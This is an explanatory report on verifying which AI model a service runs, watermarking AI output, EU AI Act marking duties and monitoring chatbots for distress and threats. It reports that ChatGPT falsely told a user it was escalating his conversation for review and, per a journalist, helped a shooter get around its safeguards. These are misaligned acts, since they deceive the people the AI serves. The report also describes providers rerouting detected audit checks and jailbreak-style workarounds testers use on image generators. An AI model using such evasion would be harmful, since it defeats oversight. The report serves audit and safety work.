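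An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees, plus a few minutes on a graphics chip. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform with ordinary settings and long answers, the method detected it at most 7% of the time, even at 25% substitution and with 400 requests. This gap is serious because a provider might serve an old version by mistake after an update, and that version may lack the latest safety fixes.

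A service that openly adds its own hidden instructions failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, a result the researchers treat separately. These failures are false alarms for someone checking only the model, but they could be useful to a safety auditor as a warning, worth following up, that the tested instructions may no longer be in place.

### When the provider can spot a check

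These calculations assume that the provider treats checks like any other request. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could instead look for checks, by matching incoming questions against known tests or watching for repeated prompts, and send any suspicious requests to the genuine model. The table again uses the 5% substitute and the perfect check.

| Share of checks the provider spots | Chance that 59 checks catch it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
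|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 59 |
| Half | 78% | 119 |
| 90% | 26% | 598 |
| All | 0% | No number is enough |

An auditor should therefore send ordinary-looking questions from ordinary accounts. Asking each question ten times, as in the 2024 test, reveals the audit. API-TAIL avoids this because it needs only one answer to each question. The auditor should also spread the checks over the day. A provider that reroutes requests only when it is busy could pass every check made in quiet hours and still give the distressed man the substitute whenever he logs on at a busy time.

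A better solution, developed by Karvonen and colleagues, is to choose which answers to check after the provider has given them. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the software adds random numbers to the scores to choose a token. A starting value called a seed determines those random numbers. If the provider uses an agreed seed, a checker with the same model can repeat the choice of tokens for any past answer.

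The repetition is rarely exact because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can vary with how many other requests the machine is handling. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, the same prompt run 1,000 times with the random choice switched off gave 80 different answers. With a shared seed, though, more than 98% of tokens matched. When a token doesn't match, the checker measures how far it was from being the one the checker would have drawn. Rounding causes a few small gaps, while a different model causes many large ones. The method distinguished a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or a couple of paragraphs. It had more trouble detecting a small change in the randomness setting when the provider and checker used different chips.

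This costs the provider almost nothing extra. But the checker needs the model's weights, so for a closed model the checker would have to be someone the developer trusts, such as an embedded evaluator. The checker would also have to read real conversations, which the distressed man might reasonably object to.

A variant checks values from inside the model and needs only two tokens to detect heavy compression. A dishonest provider can evade it by generating the answer with a substitute model, then running the genuine model over the text to produce the right values. Processing a finished text is faster than generating one, so the provider might still save money.

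### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let a provider show, without a trusted chip, that it had used the model that the auditor tested. The provider first publishes a commitment to that model, which works much like a hash. With each answer, it then produces a mathematical proof that the committed model computed this output from this input. Anyone can verify the proof without learning anything about the weights.

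Every answer comes with its own proof that the committed model produced it, so the provider can't pass off a substitute's answers by using the committed model only when it recognises a check. Users still have to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, and they need evidence that the committed model is the one that was tested.

The obstacle is the time these proofs take. Karvonen and colleagues report that one general-purpose system needed about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) to produce a proof for a single token from the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. A specialised system took 803 seconds per token for the version with 13 billion weights, after a separate preparation step of 986 seconds. At 803 seconds per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. Both models date from 2023 and are very small by current standards.

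Providers could prove only a small random sample of answers, and researchers are working on proofs that cover only selected parts of a computation. With sampling, the calculation behind the 59 checks would apply again, but the provider would have to commit to its answers before learning which ones it must prove. Even if proofs required no extra computing, they would cover only the computation, so a provider could run the right model but remove the filter between it and the user.

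### Who can use these instruments now

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (September 2026) rates the readiness of twenty ways to govern AI models while they are in use, and asks who could use each. The taxonomy covers attestation, zero-knowledge proofs and two related ideas: a certificate for each answer, like the signed statement in the last step of the attestable audit, and a provider's signature on a model's reasoning and on its requests to outside tools. It doesn't rate hashes or statistical comparison as separate instruments.

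| Instrument | Readiness | National regulator | Countries in a treaty | Companies regulating themselves | Cloud platforms and marketplaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by secure hardware | 2 to 3 years | Supporting role | Central role | Blocked | Supporting role |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 5 to 10 years | No use yet | Supporting role | Blocked | No use yet |
| Certificate for each answer | 5 to 10 years | No use yet | Supporting role | Blocked | No use yet |
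| Signed reasoning and tool requests | Now | Supporting role | Central role | Supporting role | Central role |

The ratings are mostly one person's judgment. A second rater scored the readiness of seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed on five. Some of the entries are also debatable. Ansari gives zero-knowledge proofs no role in national regulation because regulators have no working product to require, but a treaty would face the same problem. The "Blocked" rating depends on defining self-regulation as having no independent body to certify the evidence, but companies could set one up.

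The signatures available now are less useful to customers than their rating suggests. Anthropic and Google sign parts of a model's reasoning so that their own systems can recognise them when a customer sends them back. This protects the reasoning against tampering, but doesn't give the letting-agent firm independent proof of which model it is paying for.

Attestation is the most promising of the four for a regulator. Google and Amazon already rent out secure hardware. Yet when Ansari reviewed the documentation of four large model services in May 2026 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock), none offered attestation with a model's answers. Ansari attributes this to the companies' product decisions, not missing technology. If that is right, a legal duty or demand from a few large customers could change it faster than more research would.

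None of the twenty mechanisms is rated adequate against a state that runs its own servers. Checking such a state requires evidence from outside its software, such as monitoring devices attached to the chips in its data centres. The hospital patient faces a similar problem on a smaller scale if the criminals download an open model, strip out its safeguards and run it on their own machines, because they then have no customer or regulator who needs proof of what they are running.

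## Tracing AI-made images, audio and text to their source

Checking which model runs behind a service requires access to that service. Suppose a teacher finds a fake nude picture of herself on social media. She has only the picture, and she doesn't know which system made it or who used it.

If an AI system left a mark in a fake intimate picture of a student, the mark could help her convince her school that the picture is fake. It could also identify the tool, which would give the police or her lawyer a company to ask for records. The mark matters less for getting the picture taken down, because a platform should remove an intimate picture posted without consent whether or not it is real. A mark matters more when a recording uses a man's cloned voice to make racist remarks, because the platform, his employer and perhaps a court have to decide whether he said them.

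### Signed records attached to a file

One technique attaches a provenance record, a signed note about where the file came from. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. AI companies, camera makers and photo-editing programs use it.

When an AI tool makes a picture, it creates a short note with the tool's name, adds a hash of the picture, and signs both with a secret key, much as a secure chip does in attestation. If someone alters the picture or the note, the signature no longer matches, and no one without the key can forge a valid record. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company attaches these records to picture files that its model Claude makes or processes.

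The records are hard to forge but easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the record, and converting or re-saving a picture can also remove it. Someone who wants to hide a picture's origin can strip the record in seconds, and a platform that compresses uploads may remove it by accident.

### Watermarks in the content

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. In a picture, it is made of tiny pixel changes that people can't see but a detector can find. The best-known system is Google's SynthID. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it can survive a screenshot, though cropping, resizing or converting the file may damage it. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), OpenAI uses both C2PA records and SynthID, and now marks audio too.

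In text, the watermark has to be in the choice of words. Raschka explains that a watermarking program replaces the random numbers that help a model choose each token with numbers computed from a secret key and the preceding tokens. Readers don't notice the watermark, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices follow the key.

The test is easiest to follow in a simple version of the method. At each step, the key and the last few tokens split the vocabulary into two random halves, and the program favours one of them. A person writing without the key would pick from the favoured half about 50% of the time. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, and 130 of them come from the favoured halves:

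z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

Chance alone would produce a count this high in about one in 75,000 texts, so it is strong evidence about a single disputed document. But a platform that scanned 10 million human-written posts of this length would still wrongly flag about 130 of them, so it would need a stricter threshold. The calculation also treats each token as an independent trial. A repeated phrase gives the same result each time, so a careful tester counts each phrase only once.

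Short texts give much weaker results. If 13 of 20 tokens come from the favoured halves, the share is the same 65%, but z is only 1.3, and chance would produce a count at least that high 13% of the time. If someone pastes the 200 marked tokens into 600 of their own, the expected count is 430 out of 800 and z falls to 2.1. Factual passages and computer code also carry a weaker watermark, because the model has fewer words to choose from.

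Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID's method for text, which Google has used in its Gemini models since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*. When Google watermarked the answers to some Gemini users, it found no statistically significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers. The test addressed some critics' argument that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking, says that quality suffers only in very short texts. The drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

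### What a mark proves, and what its absence proves

A mark shows that a particular company's system probably made or processed the item, but not necessarily who used the system. Anthropic's watermark contains nothing about the user, so even with a clear result, the teacher would depend on records that the provider may not have kept to identify the user.

A mark also doesn't prove that AI invented the content. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers' own press releases could carry an AI mark if they use Claude to clean up or translate them. Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words to detect the watermark, which is plausible given the arithmetic above. But Anthropic confirms that translations carry the watermark, since Claude chooses every word.

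A politician caught on a genuine recording could abuse this by having an AI tool make a small change to a copy, then pointing to the mark as proof that the recording is fake. A court should therefore ask for the earliest copy it can get, ideally one with a signed record from the device that made the recording.

A missing mark is weak evidence that content is genuine. Many generators add no mark, and people who run an open model on their own machines can switch the watermark off. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 suspicious pictures, of which 500 are AI-made. If 60% of the AI-made pictures had a mark at first and half of those marks survived, 150 still have one, and 350 of the 850 unmarked pictures are AI-made. Finding no mark therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made only from 50% to 41%, so a platform that treats unmarked pictures as genuine would often be wrong.

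### The EU's duties and how to test them

The EU now requires providers to mark AI output and deployers to label some of it, and bans certain systems. Jarovsky (2026) gives two figures for the maximum fine in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The higher applies to large companies and the lower to small ones.

| Duty | Applies from | How a regulator could test it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
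| Providers mark images, audio, video and text in machine-readable form and make the marks detectable | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Generate hundreds of items, alter some, and run the detector | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Deployers visibly label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 | Collect published items that carry hidden marks and look for a label | €15 million or 3% |
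| Nobody supplies or professionally uses systems to make intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Try to make intimate images of volunteers, then report any success and time the repair | €35 million or 7% |

A provider has to supply a way of detecting its marks, because the law requires marks that can be read. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define four qualities that the marks and detectors must have, and a regulator could test each one. To test reliability, it would run the detector on several hundred new outputs and as many human-made items, then count the outputs it missed and the human-made items it wrongly flagged. To test robustness, it would crop, compress, screenshot or paraphrase the outputs and run the detector again. To test interoperability,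 it would try to read the marks with another company's software. To test effectiveness, which is whether the marks and detectors together let people recognise the system's output, it could ask ordinary users to try to identify that output.

The tester should also vary the settings that control randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, but says that six of the older ones may not reliably produce the watermark if a customer changes these settings. A test with only the standard settings would miss this. Deciding what counts as a failure is harder for the regulator, because the law sets no pass mark and requires only what is technically feasible, taking cost into account.

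The regulator can use hidden marks to find AI-made items and check that they are labelled, though it will miss items that have lost their marks. A text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so the regulator would have to ask the publisher for records of the review. Deepfakes that are obviously artistic or satirical need only a discreet notice, such as one in the credits.

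Two exemptions weaken the labelling duty in cases like the teacher's. The first is for purely personal use, and the European Commission gives the example of individuals who make deepfakes and share them on social media. A pupil who posts a deepfake of his teacher therefore doesn't have to label it, although an advertising agency would have to label one of a celebrity. The second is for platforms that only pass on other people's content. The guidelines strongly encourage them to keep the marks, but these rules don't require it, even though marks are most likely to disappear on platforms.

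### The code of practice

The law leaves the technical details to a voluntary code, which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) published in June as the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code concludes that no single technique is enough for content that might spread online. Most files must therefore have both a signed record and a watermark, as DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) explains. Plain text in a chat window can't carry a signed record, so one technique is enough there.

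Signatories must also keep existing records when their systems process someone else's file, and forbid users to remove marks. They must offer detection, normally for free, but can restrict text detectors to verified experts, as Anthropic has done. The teacher could check a picture for Claude's record with a free tool, but if someone published a fake confession in her name, she would have to ask an eligible organisation, such as a fact-checker, to test it.

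The fact-checker would then have to try each company's detector in turn. IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, expects the code to ease this problem. By 2 February 2027, signatories must either have a common way to send a query to the right detector or put a public signpost in the content that shows which one to use.

Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that more than 180 organisations had signed when the duties began in August, and the European Commission (2026) listed 266 on 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, and ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, were not on the list. They may comply in other ways, but companies that don't sign must show that their own measures are adequate and can expect more requests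 for information.

### The ban on systems that make intimate images

For a general-purpose tool, the ban depends on how well the provider's safeguards work, which a regulator can test directly. The ban applies only if the tool can produce such images reproducibly and without significant technical modification. According to the preamble to the European Union's amending regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images.

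A tester could use photographs of consenting adult volunteers and ask the system to undress them. The tester would start with plain requests, then try common workarounds, such as claiming a medical purpose or removing clothing in several small edits. Repeating each successful request would show whether the result can be reproduced. The tester could then report the workaround to the provider, which must also correct misuse that people report.

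Tools meant for making intimate images with consent need a different test. Their providers must have a way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown, so the tester could submit a volunteer's photograph with a forged consent form. Tests for child sexual abuse material are much more sensitive. The preamble allows legitimate tests of whether a system complies only where a defence under national law covers them.

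The pupil who uses such a tool at home is probably outside this ban too, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal use. That exclusion does not cover the company that supplied the tool. Criminal law may still apply to the pupil, and the preamble leaves the victim's remedies under national law intact.

### Whether providers comply

The EU's deadline for older generators passed three days ago, on 2 December, so it is too early to know how many comply. Signatures and company lists of marked models show what providers have promised. To find out whether the marks reach the public, someone would have to generate items, post them on the main platforms, download them again and count how many still carry a mark.

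National authorities share this work with the AI Office, and some are only just starting. Poland's office opened on 28 October and was the first fully set up national AI enforcement body in the EU, according to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). Anyone can complain to these authorities about a missing mark. But the teacher could hardly name the provider in her complaint, because without the mark she couldn't tell which system made the picture.

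## Monitoring a system while people use it

Version records and watermarks help people identify which system they are dealing with, but they don't show whether the system still works well or whether someone is coming to harm while using it. Somebody has to keep measuring these things after release, and with a chatbot that can mean reading private conversations.

### What practitioners told NIST

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, held three workshops on monitoring with federal officials, AI companies, academics and outside evaluators. Its staff also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks into themes. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in March, describing six categories of monitoring and a long list of obstacles. The examples in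 the table are invented.

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Counting the letting-agent assistant's wrong answers each week |
| Operational | Is the service reliable? | Recording how often the assistant is slow or unavailable |
| Human factors | How do people and the system affect each other? | Measuring whether a chatbot agrees with a user more as a conversation grows longer |
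| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Looking for accounts that probe for ways into hospital networks |
| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Checking that an employer repeats its bias test after a software update |
| Large-scale impacts | What does it do to society? | Tracking whether users see their friends less |

The distressed man's case belongs mainly under human factors. That category took up a larger share of participants' remarks than of the papers, which gave more space to security. Rao and colleagues think this may mean that researchers have neglected human factors.

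Participants had trouble finding methods they could trust, whatever they were monitoring. Some didn't know what to measure. Others didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security hole. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Many had no correct answers to compare a system's output with, and some had trouble gathering logs from the separate parts of a system. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet about what they find.

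These views come from workshop attendees, so they are a good guide to what practitioners find difficult but not to how common each difficulty is. (The NIST report gives the total attendance as over 250, but its figures for the three workshops add up to 216.) TRENDS Research's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and 9% of small companies, monitored their live AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse.

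### A procedure for a small firm

The five-person firm that sells an assistant to letting agents would probably be among the other 91%. It could start by logging the time of each answer, the tenant's question, the answer itself, the documents the assistant used, and whether a person stepped in. The log should also record the version of the firm's own instructions and, as far as the provider discloses it, the version of the model. Without the versions, the firm might notice that answers got worse one week in June but not that the provider had changed the model that week. The log can identify each tenant by a code instead of a name.

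The firm can't check every answer, so it should draw a random sample from the whole week, including nights and weekends. If it checked only the answers that tenants complained about, it would miss the mistakes that tenants believed. But a random sample contains few of the highest-stakes questions. If 2% of questions are about eviction, a sample of 400 will include about eight, so the firm should check an extra batch of eviction questions and report that result separately.

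A colleague who knows tenancy law can then grade the answers, first answering each question from the lease without seeing what the assistant wrote, so that a plausible mistake doesn't sway the grade. Two people should grade some of the same answers, because a change of grader can look like a change in the system. If the true error rate is 5% and a stricter grader marks 2% of the correct answers as wrong, the measured rate rises to about 7%.

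For other systems, correct answers are much harder to get. A hospital may wait months to learn that software missed a tumour on a scan. One paper that Rao and colleagues quote describes such answers as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

While it waits, the operator can watch for changes in what goes into the system, which specialists call data drift. TRENDS Research gives the example of a credit-scoring model trained on data from before the Covid pandemic, whose scores no longer fitted people's finances afterwards. A change in the inputs is a reason to check the system, but it doesn't prove anything is wrong. Tenants ask more about boilers every winter, and the assistant may answer those questions well. A system can also get worse while its inputs stay the same. If a new law lengthens the notice period for evictions, tenants will ask the same question and the assistant's old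 answer will be wrong.

In the last part of the procedure, the firm writes down what will trigger a response and names the person responsible for it. The firm might decide that if the error rate passes a set limit, its technical lead will route all eviction questions to a human by the next morning and then look for the cause. The letting agents would contact the tenants who got wrong answers, and the firm would check whether it had to tell an authority.

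### How long it takes to notice a change

Suppose 5% of the assistant's answers have been wrong in the past, and the firm checks 400 answers a week. The weekly result moves around by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.0109

A common rule is to set the alarm three standard errors above the usual rate, at 0.05 + 3 × 0.0109 ≈ 0.083, or 8.3%. If nothing has changed, the alarm will sound about once every ten years.

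Now suppose the provider updates the model and the true error rate rises to 7%. That is still below the limit, and most weekly results will be too. On the usual bell-curve approximation, about 16% of weekly results will exceed the limit, so the alarm will sound about one week in six, and the firm will take about six weeks on average to notice the rise. If the assistant answers 20,000 questions a week, the rise adds 400 wrong answers each week, or about 2,400 before the firm notices.

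| Alarm rule | Average time to notice a rise to 7% | False alarms if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 400 checks a week, limit at three standard errors | 6 weeks | About one in ten years |
| 400 checks, limit at two standard errors | 2 weeks | One or two a year |
| 1,600 checks, limit at three standard errors | 1.4 weeks | About one in ten years |
| 400 checks, running total | 4 weeks | About one in ten years |

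The running total in the bottom row is good for detecting small, lasting changes. Each week the firm adds the number of errors it found and subtracts 24, which is halfway between the 20 errors it expects at an error rate of 5% and the 28 it expects at 7%. The firm resets the total to zero if it goes negative and raises an alarm when it passes 13. Several slightly bad weeks in a row can raise the alarm even if no single week would.

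At three minutes per answer, checking 400 answers a week takes 20 hours, half of one employee's time. Checking 1,600 would occupy two of the firm's five people full time. The running total takes no extra staff time, so it is probably the best choice unless false alarms are quick to investigate. If they are, a limit at two standard errors is better.

The firm could also have another AI model grade the answers, and many companies do something like this. That makes a large sample affordable, but a grader built on a similar model may make the same mistakes as the assistant. A person would still need to grade a few dozen of the same answers every week to find out how far to trust the AI grader.

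### Looking for people in danger

A chatbot provider trying to find users in danger is looking for much rarer events among many more conversations. Suppose that 100 out of a million conversations show that someone is in imminent danger, and that an automated detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would produce 90 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts would be true. Although the detector is fairly accurate, safe conversations outnumber dangerous ones by about 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate produces far more false alerts than true ones.

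Human reviewers then read the alerts. Suppose they pass on 90% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones.

| Stage | Conversations showing danger | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 |
| After the detector | 90 | About 5,000 |
| After human review | 81 | 100 |
| After a second, independent review | 73 | 2 |

Whether 100 mistakes are acceptable depends on what the provider does next. If it shows the user a helpline number, a mistake does very little harm. Calling the police by mistake could send officers to the door of someone who meant no harm. A sensible provider will therefore offer help even when the evidence is weak, but require much stronger evidence before contacting the police.

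A second reviewer with the same accuracy would remove nearly all the false cases but would also discard eight more real ones. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both reviewers read the same ambiguous words and would tend to make the same mistakes.

Review also takes a lot of staff. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing the 5,090 alerts takes about 850 hours, or a week's work for 21 people. A service with a billion conversations a week would need about 21,000 reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. A provider with too few reviewers has to either raise the detector's threshold, which misses more people in danger, or let alerts wait, which can be just as bad in an emergency.

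### What OpenAI has published about distress

The most widely reported figures on distress come from OpenAI. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to Briefly's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people.

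That rate is 15 times the one in the worked example because it covers many people who are not in immediate danger. If 0.15% of the million conversations counted as real cases, the same detector would give 1,350 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones, so more than one alert in five would be real. A provider can make its detector look far more precise by defining the danger more broadly, so published accuracy figures mean little without the definition and the base rate.

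OpenAI also acknowledged that ChatGPT failed to direct people to professional help, such as crisis helplines, 9% of the time. If that rate applied to 1.2 million people a week, 108,000 of them would not be directed to help. This is a rough figure because OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of users and its 9% is a share of responses.

The distressed man is at particular risk because he has been talking to the chatbot for weeks. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards are more reliable in short conversations and may weaken in long ones, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. In a similar real case, ChatGPT encouraged a man named Allan Brooks for nearly a month to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of their conversation in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*.

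Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, found that the company's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. So a usable detector for this kind of harm existed, though the analysis doesn't establish whether OpenAI was running it on live conversations at the time. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the episode to OpenAI, it falsely said it was escalating the conversation for internal review. A link to a working report form would have helped him more.

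According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), a separate model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier signs of suicide risk or violence, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. The change is aimed at dangers that build up over time. In tests of long single conversations, OpenAI's updates improved safe responses by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. In tests across several conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively.

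These results are encouraging, but OpenAI didn't say what the rates were before. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe. The tests also used conversations that OpenAI had designed to resemble dangerous ones, so they have the same weakness as any test before release. Monitoring could provide the missing figures if OpenAI published every few months the rate of unsafe responses in a random sample of real high-risk conversations.

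A good detector also needs someone to receive its alerts. OpenAI's parental controls let parents link their account to their teenager's, and the company says it may notify them when its system and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that the alerts had not reached parents. Such a failure could be worse than having no alerts, because parents who expect a warning may assume their teenager is fine when none arrives.

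### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two members of her family at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and took her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported later that month that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT the previous June without telling the police.

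OpenAI's vice-president of global policy gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canadian ministers (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the shooter's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI closed the account but made no referral, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Standard, about a dozen employees debated the case and some urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it.

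The detector had therefore worked, and people had looked at the case. OpenAI failed in deciding what to do about it. It is harder to judge whether the decision was unreasonable on the evidence OpenAI had in June 2025. The attack was still eight months away, and outsiders would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI had closed whose owners never hurt anyone. But some trained staff saw a real threat at the time, which counts against the decision.

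OpenAI also has a system for spotting banned users who come back. It missed the shooter's second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public.

In the letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had revised its referral criteria "several months ago", which would put the change before the shooting. Under the new criteria, reviewers could refer a user who had not discussed a target, a method and a time. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would have referred the June account under its enhanced protocol. If so, reviewing closed cases again when the criteria changed might have brought this one to the police before the attack. Nobody can know whether the police would have prevented it.

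Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked for such a second look. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* quoted Solomon as the source for the claim that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had agreed to apply the new standards to previously flagged cases. OpenAI also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the thresholds its automated systems use. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reported that Altman wrote to the town in April to apologise for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the letter "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

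In September a journalist who had obtained some of the shooter's conversations reported that the shooter had got around ChatGPT's safeguards with the chatbot's help. The Canadian government said this raised serious questions about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* describes filings in a lawsuit against OpenAI which allege that the shooter had played out the attack dozens of times in her chats. If that is true, it matters a great deal how many of those chats were in the account that reviewers examined in June 2025, and how many came later or were in the other account.

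OpenAI made over 200 referrals of users to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter and didn't say which countries were involved or how many referrals led to arrests. To show whether its new criteria are too loose or still too strict, OpenAI would also have to publish how many referrals turned out to involve a real threat and how many attackers it had flagged but not referred. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including those figures.

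### Harm that monitoring can do

After Tumbler Ridge, a provider has strong reason to refer more people, and some referrals have probably protected someone. Over about two months, a man in Florida told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and local police arrested him in May. The woman told police that he had kept contacting her after she left him, and she had saved many threatening messages. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026).

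A case in Brazil is less clear. Police arrested a farmer and accused him of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody, then was released with an electronic tag and banned from approaching the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. According to Rijo, the lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

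The same gap appeared in Florida, where an officer who read the records said they contained only the user's messages, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). In that case the woman's own evidence supported the referral. In a case with weaker evidence, the chatbot's missing replies might show that the user was writing a story, or that the chatbot had suggested the violent idea. The replies might also embarrass the provider, so the provider shouldn't decide whether the police see them.

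Providers may also report users to the police more readily when they are the target themselves. Focal News, a small local outlet, reported in *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) that Anthropic had told the San Francisco police about five threats users made against its staff or offices in conversations with Claude. Anthropic handed over identifying information even when its security staff doubted that a threat was credible. Some caution is understandable because employers have a duty to protect their workers, but users who vent to a chatbot about the company behind it may not expect the police to contact them.

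US law allows a provider to disclose users' messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life. It doesn't specify how sure the provider must be, so providers choose their own error rates.

Monitoring also creates records that outlast the emergency. In the first half of 2026, governments made 146 requests to OpenAI for the content of users' conversations and other data, and 620 for information without content, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. These numbers are small for a service of ChatGPT's size, but a company that keeps fewer records has less to hand over to governments or lose to hackers.

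Monitoring's hardest harm to measure is to people who stop asking for help. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it scanned conversations and might report threats to the police, Al-Sibai reported that many users were furious. OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police automatically, out of respect for users' privacy. The distressed man may not know that. If he fears a police visit, he may hide his worst thoughts from the chatbot, or stop talking to it and have nobody else to tell. Logs don't include the messages he decided not to send, so a provider that studies only its logs will underestimate this harm. The provider could survey users about what they avoid saying and explain plainly, before a crisis, what it does and doesn't report.

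### Studying use without reading conversations

A provider can answer many questions about how people use a system without showing its staff anyone's conversations. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to do this. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short summary that leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. The tool discards groups that are too small, because a description of three people might reveal who they are. Staff see a list of topics and the size of each. They could notice, for example, that conversations about secret messages from neighbours had doubled since the last update.

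The tool protects privacy by removing detail, which limits what it can find. If it discards any group with fewer than 1,000 conversations, the 100 dangerous conversations in a million could not form their own group and would be absorbed into larger ones, such as relationship advice or creative writing. A provider could lower the minimum to 50 and see more, but individuals would then be easier to recognise.

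Removing names doesn't fully solve that problem either. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of an AI agent's activities could be enough to identify its user. They also quote Clio's developers, who acknowledged that the tool can't determine for certain what a user intended, that patterns in one company's conversations may not hold for another's, and that chats don't directly reveal AI's effects on society. A summary can also hide the problem. If the distressed man and the chatbot have spent weeks on his supposed discovery in physics, a model might summarise the conversation as help with physics.

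A provider can use this kind of analysis to learn that a harm is becoming more common and that a model needs fixing, but not to identify a user who needs help right away. To do both, it needs a separate detector for individual conversations, and therefore rules about who may read what the detector flags.

### Rules on access, retention and appeal

OpenAI has published some of its rules in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Under these rules, trained reviewers assess flagged conversations inside secure systems, with limited access to user information and a duty of confidentiality. Parents who receive an alert learn only what they need to keep their child safe and can't read the conversations. Users can appeal a ban.

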